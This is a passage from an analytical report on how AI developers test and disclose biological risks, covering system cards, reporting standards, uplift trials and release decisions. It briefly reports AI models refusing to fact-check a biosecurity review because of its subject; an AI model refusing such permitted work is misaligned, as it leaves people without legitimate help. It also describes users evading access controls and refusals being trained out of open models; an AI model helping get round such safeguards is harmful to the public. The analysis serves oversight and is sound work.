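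Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" figure of 0.8, which is probably the same threshold written another way. Epoch AI's best guess is that raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. A fivefold uplift would then equal (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8, whatever the internet group scored. By that definition, the highest possible raw uplift was 0.75, because scores couldn't exceed 100%.

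This unclear threshold apparently did no harm, because Anthropic strengthened the model's safeguards anyway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear threshold for any individual test. Critics found the 125% problem at Anthropic because Anthropic had published the numbers that led to it, so ranking companies by their visible mistakes would penalize the most open one.

### Which omissions protect the public

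The usual defence of secrecy is that the missing details are information hazards. That is a good reason to withhold the marking scheme in Anthropic's trial, which presumably described what a good plan would contain, but not the scoring range, which would be of no use to an attacker.

The table applies the same reasoning to other details that developers often leave out.

| Withheld detail | Could it help an attacker? | What the developer could still publish |
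|---|---|---|
| Questions, answers and marking schemes | Often | One example with the dangerous parts blacked out |
| Prompts, tools and other methods of elicitation | Possibly | The number of attempts, the computing budget and any safeguards active in the test |
| Scoring range, number of questions, number of test runs | Very unlikely | All of it |
| Scores of human experts on the same test | Very unlikely | All of it |
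| The result that would have changed the verdict | Unlikely | A rough level, chosen before the test |

Developers also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to attackers. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Both concerns are legitimate, but the first is about protecting the company's business, so the company shouldn't present it as a matter of public safety.

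The argument that details of a test are too hazardous to publish is also much weaker if a rival has published the same kind of detail, or if anyone can look it up in the benchmark's original paper. A systematic comparison of system cards is useful because it can show what rivals have published.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist and then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people then scored two real reports with a near-final version of the standard to see whether different readers would reach similar results.

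The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer should state which threat a test relates to and which scores would count as evidence for or against danger. It should describe the questions and the marking, including how well markers agreed with each other. It should identify the exact model, which safeguards were active and how testers elicited the model's capabilities. It should give the results with their uncertainty and the number of runs, and compare them with human performance or explain why it can't. It should also explain how the results led to its overall conclusion, what would have changed that conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

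To handle information hazards, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This would serve the same purpose as the confidential audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It doesn't cover expert probing or uplift trials, so it doesn't address the 125% problem. It also counts only what is in the report itself, even if the missing fact is in a public paper. McCaslin and colleagues reasonably want readers to have all the evidence in one place, but this means a company can score low either because it withheld evidence or because the evidence is scattered across documents.

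### Three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most tests, two of them scored separately, and then all three settled disagreements. Only one did the initial scoring of Google's card. They also sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

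OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for its best-documented test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria had each been at least partly met by at least one company, and eight of those had been fully met. Companies therefore can't use security or practicality as a general excuse for publishing nothing on those 16, since at least one competitor has published some information on each.

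Developers differed in what they omitted. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to report confidence intervals and the only one to omit human experts' scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. The expert scores were already public, so omitting them had no security benefit.

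OpenAI's choice of test format hid an improvement in virology ability between o1 and its successor, o3. In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a virology test with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where a model has to pick out all the correct options. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. But SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI had released the card, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

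All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most important were an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different verdict. The missing example question is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had published redacted examples in a 2024 study. The other two gaps are more worrying, because a reader of the three cards could not detect weak elicitation or a threshold that the developer chose after seeing the score, the two faults that did serious damage in the earlier worked example.

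Reed and colleagues chose these companies because they were already among the most open, so reporting across the industry was probably worse in spring 2025. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and there are signs that this has continued. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model had a budget of two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for one biological design task. It told the human participants to spend two to three hours. These figures let readers debate whether the model's budget was large enough.

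### Grades for safety policies

A system card covers one model. Developers also publish general safety policies, usually called frameworks, that set out what they promise to test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

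Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. That figure is the most useful because it separates what companies could already do from what nobody yet knows how to do. The gap between the imaginary company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit, which companies could introduce without a scientific breakthrough, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

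All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

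Anthropic's score of 34% means that its policy contained about a third of what the graders were looking for, after weighting. It doesn't measure how safe the company is. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also required judgement, and the ideal policy came from an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of the graders. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, though the quotations are just as useful for checking a particular promise. The grades also cover all catastrophic risks, so they can't show which company has the best policy on biology.

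### Misuse data that only the developer holds

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. The developer holds the evidence of what people actually try to do with the model, and outsiders see only what the developer releases. The five cases from September 2026 mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the company stated that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists who had evaded the controls that block access to Claude in certain countries, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

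The report includes some results that reflect well on Anthropic and others that pure advertising would have left out. The company's filters blocked the requests in the first case and limited the second researcher to its weakest models. But the operator of the platform that had reached Claude in the first case was back within days of a ban. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters hardly intervened in the last two cases, which Anthropic described as deliberate because the filters target help for novices with known weapons.

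Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and the exact agents and techniques. It said that naming the institutions could expose the scientists to harm, which is a reasonable concern but not an information hazard. These omissions leave outsiders unable to judge the central question. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in an interview for Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, that to assess a link to a weapons programme he would need a researcher's publications, institution and funding, and other evidence about the country. These are largely the facts that Anthropic removed. He thought the attempts to evade Anthropic's controls could indicate secrecy, or simply that the scientists wanted the best tools. Anthropic gave its findings in the first case to government authorities, and one of them could say publicly whether the evidence supports the account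 without naming anybody.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and "some" had notable potential for misuse. As Gounder observes, Anthropic didn't say how many. This omission is harder to defend, because five such efforts would suggest a very different problem from fifteen, and neither figure would help an attacker. Readers also can't calculate how common misuse is from the five main cases, because Anthropic picked them as the most notable.

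Anthropic's conclusions also suit its business, at least partly. It argued that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programmes like its own. The argument may well be right, but only Anthropic has seen the evidence for it, and no American law required the company to publish any of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published similar cases, so outsiders can't tell whether they have any.

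A developer can also be the only source of evidence about its own failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of dangerous biology requests for its contractors. Claude Sonnet 5 then searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The disclosure was embarrassing, which is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic publishes only what helps it. However, Anthropic discovered the failure, reviewed it with its own model and decided what to report, so readers have to trust the company at each stage.

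### Why an omission doesn't reveal its motive

People who study these documents can establish that a fact is missing, that two companies describe the same test differently, or that a company's reporting has changed. Anthropic's account of its biological tests grew from a few paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, about fifteen months later. Over part of the same period, OpenAI's became shorter. Epoch AI found that the section in the o3 card was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI may have wanted to reveal less, its staff may have been in a hurry, or both. McCaslin and colleagues regard haste as a common problem because companies write these reports to tight commercial schedules. Such haste also has a commercial cause, but it is a different fault from concealment and has a different remedy.

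The direction of a developer's mistakes is weak evidence of commercial bias. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic described the virology test as saturated, meaning that models had nearly reached the maximum score, although the best score at the time was about 44%. Epoch AI thinks this was probably an error, and it made the models look more capable than they were. OpenAI's choice of format for the same test made o3's progress look smaller, yet OpenAI clearly explained in the o3 card that it had made a different benchmark harder. Neither company's errors are all in the same direction, and there are too few of them to support a statistical argument.

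Consistently low risk estimates would not by themselves show that commercial interests had biased a developer's tests. The Singapore Consensus holds that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case, because testers often fail to find what a model can do. An evaluator with no commercial interest would have that problem too. Showing bias would require evidence that developers' estimates were lower than an independent evaluator's for the same model, with similar access and effort. Independent results of this kind are becoming less rare. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off and compared them with leading models from other developers. GPT-5.5 scored above all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of knowledge, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

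## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology, and who runs them

A model can outscore every expert on a written test and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Uplift trials can test whether a model helps beginners, but they take months and a lot of money, so researchers have run few. Two teams published such trials in February 2026, using models of the same generation, and seemed to get opposite results. AI made no significant difference in the laboratory trial, but it more than tripled beginners' accuracy on biology problems solved at a computer.

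### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked individually on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate parts of producing a virus. Participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no training in laboratory technique. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

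The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

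Other results from the same trial favour AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The step count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who gives up early misses all the later steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished. The estimate suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

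### Who paid for the trial and who could stop it

Most of the trial's authors work for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and he also helped score the three system cards described earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so AI developers helped pay for a trial of their own products.

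A ten-person advisory board assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of its members represented funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The two funders have opposite interests, because AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, while Sentinel Bio funds work against biological threats and would have less to do if the threat were small. Nothing suggests that either tried to block the paper. It came out six months after the trial ended, which is quick for a study of this size. Active Site had also told an outside forecasting group about the trial in August 2025, so somebody would have noticed if the results had never appeared.

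The funders also advised on parts of the design, though Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over it. Staff from six AI developers helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests, which may well be true of them personally, but a reader who checks only that declaration will miss the developers' role.

The trial's design made the result hard to bias. The team registered its main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the trial, the team cut the amount of virus required for success in one task to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach it. Although changing a threshold after the data are in is usually a warning sign, the team did so before learning who had used AI, so nobody could tell which group would benefit.

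### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and a little over 17% with AI. The effect is large, but the headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is probably an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies. Its confidence interval is for an odds ratio, and 17% is about three and a half times 5%.

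The evidence is weaker than 57 participants and eight benchmarks suggest, because ten people without a science background answered all the questions on six of the benchmarks, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task each. Novices with AI beat the experts' average on three of four benchmarks, but they had more time, up to an hour and a half for most of these questions compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts.

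Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. But according to the fuller text, these participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, so the figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

Zhang and colleagues worked at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data and tests, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. The acknowledgements name no outside funder. The paper defends the decision to publish but does not state who made it or who could have prevented it. It concludes that the world needs more uplift studies of this kind. That is reasonable, but two of the organisations involved would be well placed to run them. Scale AI promoted the result by saying that AI can sometimes approximate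 "years of study in biology" in hours.

### Why the two trials disagree

The usual explanation is that AI helps more with thinking than with handling cells and liquids. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, draws this conclusion. Novices lack what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have noticed this gap, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

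But much of the trouble in the laboratory began with planning rather than manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on part. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several options, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work was 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with 21% on the original count.

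Bad advice from the models explains some of these mistakes. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better advice might not have brought everyone to 41%, because people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The figure also covers only people who had AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

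The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored separate questions, while the laboratory trial's main measure required success at three tasks in a row. If AI raised a novice's chance of success at each task from 40% to 50%, and the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial of 153 people would still probably not detect that increase.

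On the one benchmark where AI gave no advantage, Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. AI may help beginners partly by finding the right source quickly, and people with eight weeks to search can do more of that themselves.

### Trials with newer models

Both trials used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for the planning stage, but only a trial can show how much of the improvement would carry over to lab work.

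No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open model, describes a small planning trial in which the comparison group used Kimi K3, an open model from a Chinese competitor, instead of the internet alone. This design measures marginal risk, which is sensible when a rival's model is already available to everyone. But comparisons with rivals have the weakness noted earlier, that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

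Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a cheaper kind of trial, a pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees with no laboratory experience did a basic exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Pilots like this, with ten people or fewer, help researchers plan a larger trial, but they can't detect a moderate effect.

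### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Because trials are slow, developers rely heavily on question tests, and the Virology Capabilities Test has been one of the most influential. SecureBio built it from 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. Three dozen expert virologists averaged 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists. Reflection AI gives the number of questions as 279, so scores in different reports may be based on different sets of questions.

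The scoring makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is, because one misjudged statement loses the whole question. If we assume for simplicity that every question has five independent statements of equal difficulty, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would get about 22% of whole questions right, which is the experts' score. The models' 60% corresponds to judging about 90% of statements correctly. The models still have a clear lead, but the experts no longer appear to know almost nothing.

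A high score is also weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or be able to recognise a wrong answer. *BioTIER*, which SecureBio's own staff wrote, describes the test as one step closer to the laboratory than tests of plain knowledge. It says human trials are closer still, but too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

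*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this literature to examine how far the tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, partly for a government contractor, and now runs a research programme at the University of Virginia. He also ran into a drawback of current safeguards when he asked AI models to check the facts in his review and nearly all of them refused because of its subject.

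A large uplift in a laboratory would not translate directly into risk, because an attacker also needs intent, materials and the luck to avoid attention. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. These are only judgments, and the same forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed. But doubling the chance of such an outbreak would matter a great deal, so a large laboratory uplift would still be a serious finding.

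### The sceptics and their critics

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known sceptical case. It reviews four early studies of whether AI helps people plan an attack. In the earliest, students used AI, but there was no comparison group. RAND then found no significant difference between people with and without AI in a study of 45, and OpenAI found none in a study of 100. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but didn't publish the sample size. Peppin and colleagues conclude that AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. They argue that information is only an early step in an attack, and that research should cover the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities.

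Four of the thirteen authors worked for companies that sell AI models, three at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral. Cohere later received the lowest grade in SaferAI's comparison of safety policies, and Epoch AI found no published biological tests from Mistral. Companies that spend little on biological testing have an interest in the view that it isn't urgent. The other nine authors worked at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, and several have no evident stake in the question.

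The paper's main weakness is how it treats inconclusive results. The caption to its table of studies says that every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase, though the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The paper then concludes from the lack of significant differences that AI does not meaningfully raise the risk. Small trials can't support that conclusion, for the reason the laboratory trial showed.

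Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest is *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives less protection than many people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak work at SecureBio, and their argument is expert judgment based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The novices' 6.6% success rate with the internet alone is some evidence against it. The reanalysis of the transcripts is a stronger reply, because it shows that a good part of the apparent skill barrier came from wrong advice, which developers can fix.

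The sceptics were probably right about the evidence in 2024. Since then, Zhang and colleagues have found a large benefit on digital tasks, so the claim that no comparison shows significant uplift is out of date. The argument about the whole chain has held up better, because AI helped least in the trial with the most realistic tasks.

### Where an interest could enter

Someone who wanted a reassuring result could get one without falsifying data by testing an old model. The models in the laboratory trial were current when it began, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer ones by the time it was published. That six-month delay was unavoidable, but a sponsor with a veto over publication could add another six months by asking for further review of information hazards. The results would then apply to models that few people still used.

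The effect of a trial's length is harder to predict. In the cell-growing task, people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. If the trial had ended sooner, fewer people in the internet group would have had time to catch up, and AI might have looked more useful. But even fewer people would have completed the full sequence, making the result on the main measure even less informative.

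As in the hypothetical trial described earlier, the same data can support opposite headlines, both accurate, depending on which measure is treated as the main one. Among all participants, 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference is significant. Readers can tell which headline to trust if one main measure was registered in advance.

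The most consequential choice is how to interpret "no significant difference". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* carefully states that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which the interval supports. Whether that is enough depends on the size of effect that would matter. Anthropic's acquisition trial used a fivefold uplift as its threshold, and a result with an upper limit of 2.62 would fall safely below it. The same result could not rule out a twofold uplift. A developer that has to show its model is safe should therefore name the threshold first and then show that the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the easiest way to pass is to run a small trial, which is less likely to detect a difference.

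### Do the results vary with the funder?

The table covers the main trials that compared AI with the internet and published some result.

| Trial | Who ran it | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Think tank | 45 | No significant uplift in planning |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Developer | 100 | No significant uplift in planning |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | Developer | Not published | Minor uplift, significance unclear |
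| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Developer | Small | Uplift that contributed to stronger safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Non-profit, partly funded by developers' industry body | 153 | No significant uplift on the main measure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Supplier to developers, with a non-profit evaluator and universities | 57 | Large uplift on digital tasks |

Six trials are too few to tell whether the funder affects the result. Developers reported some uplift in two of their three trials, and other organisations in one of three, which is the opposite of what one would expect if developers were hiding danger. But even if all three developers' trials had found no uplift and all three others had found some, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. The trials also differ in their models, tasks and participants, any of which could explain the results better than funding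 does. Researchers could measure the effect of sponsorship on drug trials only because they had many trials to compare.

The table can't include trials that a developer ran but never published. This gap matters more than any of the differences the table shows, because a commercial interest would do the most damage in an unpublished trial and be hardest to detect there.

The trials are also less independent of each other than their funding sources would suggest. Peppin and colleagues noticed that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four early studies they reviewed. SecureBio now has a similar position. It wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and led the reanalysis with RAND. Its staff co-authored the digital trial, and one of them sat on the committee that decided which participants in the laboratory trial had attended enough to count. Few people have the expertise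 for this work, so some overlap is inevitable, but a mistaken assumption shared by this group could affect almost every study. RAND states in its reports that its clients and donors have no influence over its findings. Such a rule addresses pressure from funders, but it can't correct for the same specialists writing the tests, running the trials and reviewing the results.

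## Decisions to release models and changes to the thresholds

A worrying biological test result can cost a developer money only once it has to decide how to respond. It can hold the model back, pay for safeguards, argue that the result falls short of the threshold, or change the threshold. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the largest developers made decisions of all four kinds and usually published part of their reasoning.

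### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never applied to a model before. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't claim that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule out that ASL-3 was necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, had improved less, so Anthropic left it under the older protections.

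The decision seems to have been a fairly small commercial burden for Anthropic. It expected the new filters to need only "moderate" extra computing power and to block few legitimate requests. The filters were also ready for the launch, because Anthropic had started work on them after the previous model, before it knew whether the next one would need them. Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying, "We really don't want to impact customers."

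Commercial considerations affected how much Anthropic's filters covered. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Kaplan said that they targeted the most destructive ones, not every weapon that could kill people. According to Perrigo, Anthropic wanted to avoid making Claude less helpful than its rivals. In a separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. But a company that cared only about revenue could have declared Opus 4 below the threshold. Epoch AI also considered the evidence inconclusive, and outsiders would have struggled to contradict such a decision. Anthropic reserved the right to drop the protections if further tests cleared the model, but *BioTIER* records that the company was still applying equivalent ones to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

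Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold can also be convenient. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force at Opus 4's launch, which Anthropic had revised eight days earlier, set general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Lovely disclosed that a funder of his reporting had also invested in Anthropic, which would, if anything, have discouraged the criticism.

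OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical ability, the first time it had done so for any launch, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI's policy defines a High model as one that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and described the rating as a precaution.

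An assessor who wanted to rate ChatGPT agent below High could have found support in the test results. The model did no better than earlier models on a virology test, and it scored below the median expert on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it answered four of ten hard questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

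OpenAI explained the High rating by saying that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that several improvements could together cross a threshold even if each looked minor. This is a good answer to a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before. Anthropic's later assessments show how the weakness can arise. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and then described Opus 4.8 as likely to match or exceed Opus 4.7. Over a series of such steps, a company's models could become much more capable without the company ever reporting a large increase.

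OpenAI published no figure for what the rating cost, and it launched the product the same day. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) described growing competition to build such agents, so a delay could have been expensive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a model for other developers. A more sceptical blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had the security against theft that its own policy requires for a High model, and that outsiders couldn't have checked such a claim. Both may be right, since NTI was judging the rating and the blog post was judging what OpenAI did about it. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

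### gpt-oss and the price of caution

Precaution costs a developer much more when safeguards don't work. On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Users can train away the models' refusals and run them privately without the filters on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can't recall the models, so a High rating would probably have meant cancelling the release.

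Under OpenAI's policy, testers should allow for this by retraining a model themselves if the company plans an open release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, did this with gpt-oss and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Acting as the attacker, they gave the model access to a web browser and trained it to do as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially.

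That was a much tougher test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI had just described its earlier models as on the cusp of High. It treated ChatGPT agent as dangerous because small improvements might have taken it past the High threshold, and released gpt-oss because it was somewhat less capable than o3, which was close to that threshold. The two decisions are consistent if the gap between gpt-oss and o3 was large enough. But under OpenAI's own policy, any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of it. An irreversible release therefore calls for a wider safety margin than a product that the company can change quickly. A wide margin would have prevented OpenAI from releasing gpt-oss, whereas for ChatGPT agent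 it only required some safeguards.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including SecureBio and METR, to examine its method. It reported in the model card that they had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory troubleshooting and a new test whose answers the model could not have seen. These changes made the worst case more realistic, which is evidence that the review had some effect. But any of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI didn't follow might have mattered more than the nine it did. The reviewers were commenting on the method, and OpenAI still made the decision to release the model.

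OpenAI earned nothing directly from free downloads, but it presumably gained goodwill among developers, many of whom were building on Chinese open models. That goodwill is a commercial motive, though a weaker one than subscription revenue.

### The argument over marginal risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess its marginal risk. Developers also use marginal risk to decide how strict their safeguards should be, and OpenAI added this reasoning to its policy in April 2025.

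OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High, at which a model could, for instance, enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat.) OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Under the framework, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

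An example with invented figures shows why this reasoning is both correct and dangerous. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, A and B, and the yearly chance of a biological attack depends on which of them the public can use.

| Models available | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| Only A | 2.0% |
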